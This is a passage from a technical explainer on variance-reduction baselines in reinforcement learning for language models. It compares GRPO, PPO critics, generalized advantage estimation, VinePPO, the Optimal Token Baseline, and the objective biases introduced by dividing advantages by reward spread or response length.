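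Group baselines have become common in open models as well as in research. Zhou and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models among the systems that confirmed GRPO's usefulness after DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 responses, large enough that estimating the average adds very little noise. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) applies the leave-one-out baseline to agents that search for information over many steps, treating everything the agent writes in an attempt as one long response.

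## Baselines that change within a response

A group average gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the outcome. A baseline that changes as the text grows can remove some of the resulting noise. Estimating the value function at each point can also credit the step that changed the odds of success.

### Credit for each step

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem 30% of the time. The table shows two of its solutions, which share their first two steps. The value after each step is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there, and the step's advantage is the change in value.

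| Step | Value, correct solution | Advantage | Value, wrong solution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the right substitution | 0.90 | +0.60 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 3. Expands the expression | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.10 (sign error) | −0.80 |
| 4. States the answer | 1 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |

With a single baseline of 0.3, every token in the correct solution gets an advantage of +0.7 and every token in the wrong one gets −0.3. The restatement gets as much credit as the substitution in the correct solution, and the substitution gets as much blame as the sign error in the wrong one.

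These mistakes average out over many samples, but they add noise. Solutions that contain the substitution succeed 90% of the time, so its tokens get an advantage of 0.6 on average, which is correct. At the start of step 3, where the value is 0.9, the average squared advantage is 0.45 with a baseline of 0.3 and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9. After the sign error, where the value is 0.1, the average squared advantage is 0.13 with a baseline of 0.3 and 0.10 with no baseline.

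*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each reasoning step on a subset of MATH and found that most steps barely changed it. For agents that search the web or run programs, the value can jump after a single result. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that the squared gap between the value at each state and a fixed baseline could become much larger as they allowed more turns.

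### What the baseline may depend on

A token's baseline may depend on the prompt and all the text before that token, but not on the token itself. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this rule, which allows any function of the states and actions that precede the current action.

The baseline may use information that the policy is not given, such as a reference solution. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, state that it is sufficient for this hidden information to be independent of the next token, given the text so far.

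A token's baseline can't depend on text that comes after the token, because the token influences that text. For example, if the baseline were the value just after the token, the final reward minus the baseline would average zero whichever token the model chose, so the model would learn nothing from it.

Training code can also break the rule by accident. If it fits a baseline network to the current batch and then uses the network to compute baselines for the same batch, the baselines depend on the sampled actions through their rewards. A large enough network could memorize every reward and reduce all the advantages to zero.

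### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline can depend on the chosen action if the algorithm adds back what this removes from the average update. For an action $a$ with score $\psi$, taken in state $s$, and a baseline $\phi(s,a)$, the corrected estimate is

$$\big(r - \phi(s,a)\big)\,\psi + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

where the expectation is over actions from the policy. In the two-answer example with rewards of 1 and 0, setting $\phi$ equal to the reward makes the first term zero. The second term is then $p(1-p)$, the exact gradient, with no noise. Of course, this requires knowing the reward for both answers in advance.

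Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported large gains from learned versions of $\phi$ on simulated robots. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) re-examined these results by splitting the gradient variance into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it picks in each state, and everything that happens afterward. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the variance from the action, and a good state-dependent baseline already removes much of that.

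On a simulated humanoid, when the learning signal was the discounted return, randomness after the action dominated the variance, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. Generalized advantage estimation reduces that randomness, and with it a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned action-dependent baseline gave about the same variance as a learned state-dependent one, and both did much worse than their exact versions.

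Tucker and colleagues then traced the earlier gains to the published code. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the estimate by a standard deviation but left the correction term unscaled, which biased the gradient. With both terms scaled, Q-Prop did no better than trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO. A second paper had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but its value function was poorly trained, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline gave a comparable reduction. A third paper's continuous-control code had two serious errors, and the improvement disappeared after they were fixed.

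In these experiments, one biased method gave the best results on the humanoid, but biased variants were unstable on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to be most useful where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff. In their own tests, changing the value function to account for the time left in each episode outperformed the action-dependent baseline without adding bias.

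### Generalized advantage estimation

Training code fits PPO's critic by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, turns these predictions into an advantage for each token. It starts from the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is now the critic's prediction and $r_t$ is zero for every token but the last. The value after the last token is zero. If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ is the token's advantage.

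Adding up the errors over the next $k$ tokens cancels all the intermediate predictions and leaves $V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$, or $r - V(s_t)$ if the sum reaches the end of the response. A short sum relies on the critic's opinion of the near future, while a full sum uses the actual reward. GAE averages the sums of all lengths with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, which simplifies to

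$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $r - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient, but the estimate contains all the randomness of the rest of the response. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone. This removes the later randomness, but the gradient is biased unless the critic is accurate.

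The next table shows the advantages for the correct solution above under two critics, with each step counted as one action. One critic predicts the true values, and the other predicts 0.3 throughout.

| Step | Accurate, $\lambda=0$ | Accurate, $\lambda=0.5$ | Accurate, $\lambda=1$ | Flat, $\lambda=0$ | Flat, $\lambda=0.5$ | Flat, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
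| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the flat critic and $\lambda = 0$, only the final step gets any credit, and more samples would not correct this. With $\lambda = 1$, the flat critic gives the same advantages as a single baseline of 0.3. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because it can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. They still recommend intermediate values of $\lambda$, which worked well in their experiments with simulated walking robots.

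### Why critics fail on long responses

Developers carried over to language models a value of $\lambda$ typical in robotics and video games, 0.95. But in *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out that $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so a token 100 places before the end receives almost none of the final reward directly. In a response of 10,000 tokens, nearly every advantage depends on differences between the critic's predictions. If the critic also trains on targets computed with $\lambda = 0.95$, it learns about early tokens mostly from its own predictions for later ones.

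Developers often initialize the critic from the reward model, which makes this worse. The reward model was trained to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the critic's predictions therefore rose along a response, which made the temporal-difference errors positive on average. These errors accumulate backward, so early tokens got the largest advantages. The model learned to write shorter responses, and its accuracy on mathematics fell.

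Even a critic that seems well trained may fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained critics whose predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critics gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critics' accuracy was close to chance. A critic can explain much of the variance just by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare steps within one solution.

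Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call a related problem value flattening. They estimated true values by sampling many continuations from points within a response, and found that these values often jumped while the critic's predictions barely moved. One cause they propose comes from the training loss. With a single final reward $r$ and $\lambda = 1$, every token has the same target, so the loss on predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with average $\bar v$ is

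$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - r)^2 = (\bar v - r)^2 + \frac1T \sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. In the correct solution above, the true values before the four steps are 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Predicting these values gives a loss of 0.248, while predicting their average, 0.6125, at every step gives 0.150.

Despite this identity, a critic still gets the lowest expected loss over many responses by predicting the true value at each point rather than a flat value, because the true value is the average reward from that point. The penalty matters when the critic has limited data or capacity. A second proposed cause is that neighboring tokens produce nearly identical updates because they share almost all their preceding text.

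### Attempts to repair the critic

Yuan and colleagues proposed value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which changes PPO in two ways. First, it trains the critic on responses from the frozen policy before reinforcement learning begins. Second, it trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, but keeps a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy to limit noise.

With a 32-billion-parameter model and a limit of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO 38.9%. When only the policy's $\lambda$ was changed, VC-PPO scored 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Even at 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens later has a weight of only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the policy's advantage estimates still depended mainly on the critic for most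 of a long response. The drop at 1 therefore suggests that the pretrained critic provided useful information.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate value function can bias the policy gradient in this scheme, although Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary one adds no bias. The prediction they subtract at the current token adds none, but the estimate also uses later predictions in place of the reward, and errors in those do bias it, as the proof in the GAE paper implies.

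VAPO builds on VC-PPO and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $\ell$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}$$

The advantage then depends mainly on the next $\alpha\ell$ tokens. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 50 tokens for a 1,000-token response and 500 for a 10,000-token response, compared with 20 for a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. The window is a constant fraction of the response, and beyond it the policy relies on the critic. The final reward still has almost no direct weight in the first token's advantage, about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or two billionths.

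*VAPO* reports these scores on the 2024 AIME, with a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| DAPO, a method without a critic | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Critic pretraining made the largest difference. The lead over DAPO is harder to attribute to the critic, because VAPO also adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers. Removing that loss lowered the score to 54%.

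*Bringing Value Models Back*, a 2026 paper that proposes a generative critic, adopts VC-PPO's pretraining and its $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic but describes them as insufficient for effective value learning. It also argues that value estimates act as a baseline and leave the expected objective unchanged, which again holds only if the policy uses $\lambda = 1$ or the critic is exact.

To reduce value flattening, Li and colleagues train the critic on only three widely spaced tokens per response. This restricts the variance penalty to three predictions and avoids many near-duplicate updates. Compared with standard PPO, the method lowered the squared error of value estimates by 36% at 30% of the way through a response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. It also improved the accuracy of the trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

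*TPPO* (2026) describes two other approaches. HL-Gauss PPO trains the critic by classification instead of regression. SPPO treats the whole response as one action, which avoids unstable token-level estimates but cannot assign credit to individual steps.

### Values from fresh continuations

A language model can resume from any partial response, so the value of a partial response can be estimated without a critic. At each reasoning step, VinePPO samples $K$ new continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards to estimate the value. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and all tokens in the step share this advantage. The policy does not train on the sampled continuations.

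The gradient is unbiased for any $K$, because the estimate before the step does not depend on the step's tokens and the estimate after it is correct on average. More continuations only reduce the noise. If a step leaves the chance of success at 0.5, each estimate has a variance of $0.25/K$, so the difference between the two has a variance of 0.056 with the default $K = 9$ and 0.5 with $K = 1$. With an accurate critic, subtracting the true value from a single final reward gives a variance of 0.25, so using a single continuation is noisier than using an accurate critic.

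The method requires a lot of sampling. A response with ten equally long steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about as many tokens as 50 full responses. In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, fast generation software kept the increase in training time much smaller than the increase in tokens. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO avoids storing a critic, which needs 112 GB of GPU memory for the larger model.

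VinePPO's updates took longer, but its better advantages let it reach PPO's best accuracy in less time overall. It needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time with the larger model, and 9 times fewer updates and 3.0 times less time with the smaller one. When each method trained on the same number of responses, VinePPO's final accuracy on MATH and GSM8K was higher than that of PPO, GRPO and the leave-one-out method. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder of the two. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

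VinePPO's estimates also became more accurate later in a solution, when the outcome was more certain, whereas the critic's errors grew. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed. However, the problems they tested needed fairly short solutions. A response of 50,000 tokens has more steps to evaluate and longer continuations to sample from most of them, so the compute required grows roughly with the square of the length unless the steps also get longer.

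### The Optimal Token Baseline

*The Optimal Token Baseline* takes a cheaper approach that needs neither a critic nor extra continuations. Li and colleagues give each token position its own baseline $B_t$, calculated from the rewards of the group. With a single final reward, the gradient estimate is $\sum_t \psi_t\,(r - B_t)$. Setting the derivative of its expected squared length with respect to $B_t$ to zero gives

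$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - B_t)\lVert\psi_t\rVert^2\big] + \sum_{k \ne t} \mathbb{E}\big[(r - B_k)\,\langle\psi_k, \psi_t\rangle\big] = 0$$

where $\langle\psi_k, \psi_t\rangle$ is the inner product of two tokens' scores. Solving this exactly would require storing a vector as large as the model for every token, so the derivation makes two approximations.

The first assumes that the scores within a response point in similar directions. It replaces the second sum with $(r-B_t)$ times the squared lengths of all the other scores. The solution is then the same at every position, and equals the score-weighted average reward that minimizes variance for a whole response. The second approximation counts only the squared lengths up to the current token, $W_t = \sum_{j \le t} \lVert\psi_j\rVert^2$, which gives

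$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}$$

Suppose a group contains one correct and one wrong response. If the wrong one has accumulated a $W_t$ of 3 by some position and the correct one only 1, the baseline there is 0.25. If both have reached 4 by a later position, the baseline there is 0.5. Responses that have ended drop out of the average, so when wrong responses run longer, the baseline falls toward the end, much as the value would.

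Li and colleagues avoid computing a gradient for each token by estimating $\lVert\psi_t\rVert^2$ from the model's output probabilities, with the same formula they use to weight whole responses. The formula assumes that the estimate is proportional to the true value, which is enough because a constant factor cancels out of $B_t$. This assumption is well founded in the last layer, where the squared gradient norm equals the estimate times the squared length of the layer's input, and normalization keeps that length nearly constant.

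The derivation is less rigorous than the name suggests. It assumes that token scores consistently point the same way, but for samples from the current policy, the inner product of two different tokens' scores averages exactly zero. The group estimate also includes the response's own reward and weight, which introduces a bias. This bias shrinks as the group grows, but unlike the bias of the group mean, it is not a common factor that changing the learning rate can offset. The baseline also varies with position but not with each response's content at that position, so it cannot identify the step that changed the odds of success.

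The experiments are more encouraging. For an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems without tools, the method's best score on the 2025 AIME was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO, and its best on the 2024 AIME was 37.3%, compared with 31.4%. The lead was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model that could write and run Python code over up to five turns. The table shows the best accuracy (in percent) that each method reached while training the 7-billion-parameter model.

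| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.5 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| Average of the other responses | 20.1 | 25.0 | 62.4 | 76.1 |
| Average weighted by length | 20.8 | 29.9 | 64.8 | 76.9 |
| Average weighted by estimated squared score | 21.2 | 30.6 | 62.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid attempts | 26.7 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 28.1 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 84.7 |

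Much of the benefit seems to come from stability. The Optimal Token Baseline avoided the collapses that ended training with the other baselines and remained stable in tests with 16,000-token responses or ten turns. Groups of four responses performed about as well as groups of 32, and generated 66% fewer tokens in total without tools and 68% fewer with them. A variant that weighted each reward by the current token's squared score alone, instead of the running total, did worse.

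### Multi-step agents

Baselines that change within a response should be most useful for agents, which can take dozens of actions before receiving any reward. Jiang and colleagues report that GRPO became unstable as interactions grew longer, while PPO stayed stable but learned slowly because its critic needed time to train.

Their alternative, hindsight policy optimization, uses a pretrained text encoder to place similar actions close together, even if their wording differs. It then compares the actions in successful attempts with those in all attempts to derive an advantage for each step, which it combines with the advantage of the whole attempt. Pooling similar actions reduces noise, but may give the wrong credit when two similar commands have very different effects.

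Wei and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with over 1,200 training runs. They focus on the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers largely ignore its size. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average and the true gradient, and $\nu$ its variance divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

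$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ because its critic is biased but reduces noise, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two cosines are equal at 1,500 attempts.

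Longer tasks tend to move this crossover to larger batches. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and the average squared score of each action is at most $C$, the variance of plain REINFORCE over $H$ actions is at most $CH$. This is only an upper bound, but Wei and colleagues also measured more relative noise at longer horizons in their control tasks.

They tested PPO with VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ at three settings of $\alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more reliance on the critic. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO matched or beat PPO. "PPO leads" means PPO was still ahead at the largest batch they tried.

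| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
| Mathematics, one turn | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
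| Computer terminal, up to 64 turns | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model typed commands into a computer, with up to 65,536 tokens of context. PPO led GRPO until the batch reached 2,048 attempts, the largest size tested. In mathematics, GRPO caught up by 1,024 attempts at every setting.

The critic had an advantage in these comparisons because it could see information hidden from the policy, which in mathematics was the reference answer and a worked solution. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, so they do not account for variation between runs. Wei and colleagues found that, after accounting for the computation a critic needs, using one was worthwhile mainly at small training budgets. Once the batch was large enough for GRPO to match PPO, GRPO needed less computation.

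## Dividing by the spread of rewards

Subtracting a group's average reward preserves the direction of the expected update, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. This division gives some prompts more weight than others, so the expected update for a batch no longer points in the direction that raises the average success rate fastest.

### The arcsine objective

Suppose a checker gives rewards of 1 and 0, and the group is so large that its average and standard deviation equal their true values, $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

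$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At $p = 0.1$ they get 3 and −0.33, and at $p = 0.9$ they get 0.33 and −3. The average squared advantage is 1 on every prompt.

The divisor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it comes out of the average:

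$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\psi] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The last step holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht (2025) use this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* to show that, in the large-group limit, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$.

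This function rises from 0 to $\pi$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, and it is steepest at the two ends. Raising a success rate from 0 to 0.1 increases the function's value by 0.64, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.20. The slope is the weight that training gives to a small improvement. It is 3.33 at $p = 0.1$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$, so a gain of one percentage point counts 1.67 times as much on the harder prompt, where $p = 0.1$.

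Hard prompts still do not dominate the update. In the two-answer example, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Scaling changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, so the expected gradient is still larger for the prompt of medium difficulty, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

### The correction for small groups

Real groups often contain only eight or sixteen responses, and the standard deviation then depends on how many happen to be correct. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the scaled update for the prompt is exactly

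$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{correct}} - \bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars denote average scores. Without scaling, the same difference is multiplied by the standard deviation squared.

On average, the difference between the two mean scores in a mixed group is $\nabla_\theta\,p/(p(1-p))$. The weight on an improvement in $p$ is therefore

$$w_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right)$$

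The approximation works for large groups. The table gives exact values for a group of eight.

| Success rate | Weight, large group | Weight, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

In groups of eight responses, an improvement at $p = 0.1$ counts only 1.25 times as much as one at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.1$, 43% of these groups contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. The weight also has a ceiling. A bound in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) implies that, as the success rate goes to zero, the weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ for groups of $G$ responses, or 2.65 for groups of eight. Davis and Recht derive the exact objective for any group size, accounting for the small constant that training code adds to the standard deviation. A larger constant brings the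 objective closer to $p$ itself.

Bay and Yearick estimated the practical effect of scaling using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They treated each problem as a separate two-answer policy. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without scaling and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

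### Dividing by response length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known criticism of GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They object to the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts, which they call a difficulty bias. They also object to a second division in GRPO, which divides each response's advantage by its length $\ell$ because the loss is averaged over the response's own tokens.

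Dividing by length changes what the model learns to write. With $b$ held fixed, the score identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{\ell}\,\psi\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{\ell}\right]$$

so training proceeds as if the reward were $(r-b)/\ell$. Take $b = 0.5$ and measure length in thousands of tokens. A correct answer is then worth 0.5 at 1,000 tokens and 0.125 at 4,000, while a wrong answer is worth −0.5 at 1,000 tokens and −0.125 at 4,000. The model can do better by making its correct answers shorter and its wrong answers longer.

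The baseline is no longer harmless here, because subtracting it before dividing is the only source of the pressure toward long wrong answers. With $b = 0$, a wrong answer has zero advantage at any length. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when training used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used correct ones alone.

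Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that dividing by response length biases the updates to an opening shared by every response in a group. The opening's tokens should get no net update, because the advantages sum to zero, but the advantages no longer cancel once each is divided by the length of its response. Suppose a group has one correct response of 1,000 tokens and one wrong response of 4,000, with advantages of 1 and −1. The shared opening gets a net weight of $1/1000 - 1/4000$, so it becomes more likely only because the correct response was shorter.

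Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, omits the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. They also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where every text sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

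In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods at first, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with comparable accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training showed the same difference in length. Many researchers had taken the growing responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, as a sign of emerging reasoning. These results suggest that some of the growth may come from the loss function.

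The experiments removed both divisions together, and the predicted symptom, longer wrong answers, follows from the length term. They therefore support the objection to length division much better than the objection to difficulty weighting. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a smaller test that found little effect on accuracy. After 80 training steps on GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division. The gap between standard GRPO and these runs is about as large as the difference between the two runs themselves.

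### Scaling as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the spread of rewards as a way to choose the step size. The largest safe step along a gradient is inversely proportional to the curvature of the objective. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. The curvature is therefore small for a prompt that the model nearly always fails, so a longer step is safe.

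Dividing by the standard deviation is safer than dividing by the variance, because a long step can move the model to a point where the curvature is greater. Ge and colleagues show that within a distance proportional to the standard deviation, the curvature is at most a multiple of the standard deviation.

Their convergence bound for scaled updates is the bound for unscaled ones multiplied by

$$C = 2.5 \times \text{average standard deviation of rewards}$$

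with the average taken over prompts and training steps. Scaling gives the better bound if this average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 0.2 or 0.8. In runs on the easier and harder parts of GSM8K, $C$ ended at 0.28 and 0.45.

The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct response per prompt, and orthogonal gradients for different prompts. Under this last assumption, progress on one prompt doesn't make the model worse at another, so the weights affect only how fast the model learns each prompt. The difficulty weighting that Liu and colleagues criticize matters most when progress on one prompt does make the model worse at another.

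Ge and colleagues tested these premises on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each prompt's estimated curvature correlated with its reward variance at the same point in training, with a coefficient of 0.41, but did not correlate significantly with its variance at other points. Gradients for different prompts were nearly at right angles at first but became more aligned or opposed as training went on.

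They then trained the same model with three kinds of scaling, always subtracting the group average. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

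All three used the learning rate that worked best without scaling, so this choice did not favor the scaled versions. The methods performed similarly for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that produced any gradient had similar success rates. A gap opened as success rates spread out, reached about 7 points on the harder problems by step 300, and then narrowed.

Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. In a single run on harder MATH problems, group scaling finished about 6 points ahead of no scaling on AMC, another mathematics competition. On a problem set where the model could already solve 68%, three runs per method gave 85.9% with group scaling and 86.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues note that with eight responses per group, the divisor can favor one mixed group over another by a factor of at most 1.5. The abstract of an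 earlier version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* said that scaling consistently improves stability and convergence, a broader claim than these results support.

A fourth method in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, IS-GRPO, helps separate the effect of step size from that of the objective. It draws prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so the expected update again points toward a higher average success rate. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above the method without scaling, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. Ge and colleagues attribute the lead to drawing fewer prompts that the model always solves. If the lead is real, developers can use the spread of rewards to improve training without adopting the arcsine objective.

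Larger steps on low-variance prompts can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when an estimate contains noise that does not shrink with the reward variance, dividing by the spread of rewards amplifies the estimate's squared error in inverse proportion to that variance. Such noise may come from a reward model or an erratic test environment, but not from a perfectly reliable checker.

### Bias or choice of objective

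Whether the extra weight is a bias depends on what the developer wants to maximize. Scaled updates are biased estimates of the gradient of the average success rate, but valid estimates of the gradient of a different objective. Davis and Recht show that several common methods differ in the objective whose gradient they estimate. The table lists each method's objective for large groups and the weight that objective puts on a small improvement in $p$.

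| Method | Objective | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Imitating correct samples only | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Dividing by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

Every objective in the table increases with $p$. A model with enough capacity to solve every prompt would maximize all four, and if there were only one prompt, all four would give expected updates in the same direction. The choice of objective matters when the model lacks the capacity or training time to solve every prompt. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to $p$ itself, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

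Bay and Yearick call scaling a modeling choice and give an example where it helps. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of their 6,000 simulated prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without it. This is weak evidence about language models, because each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so training on one could not interfere with the others. Some of the difference may also come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

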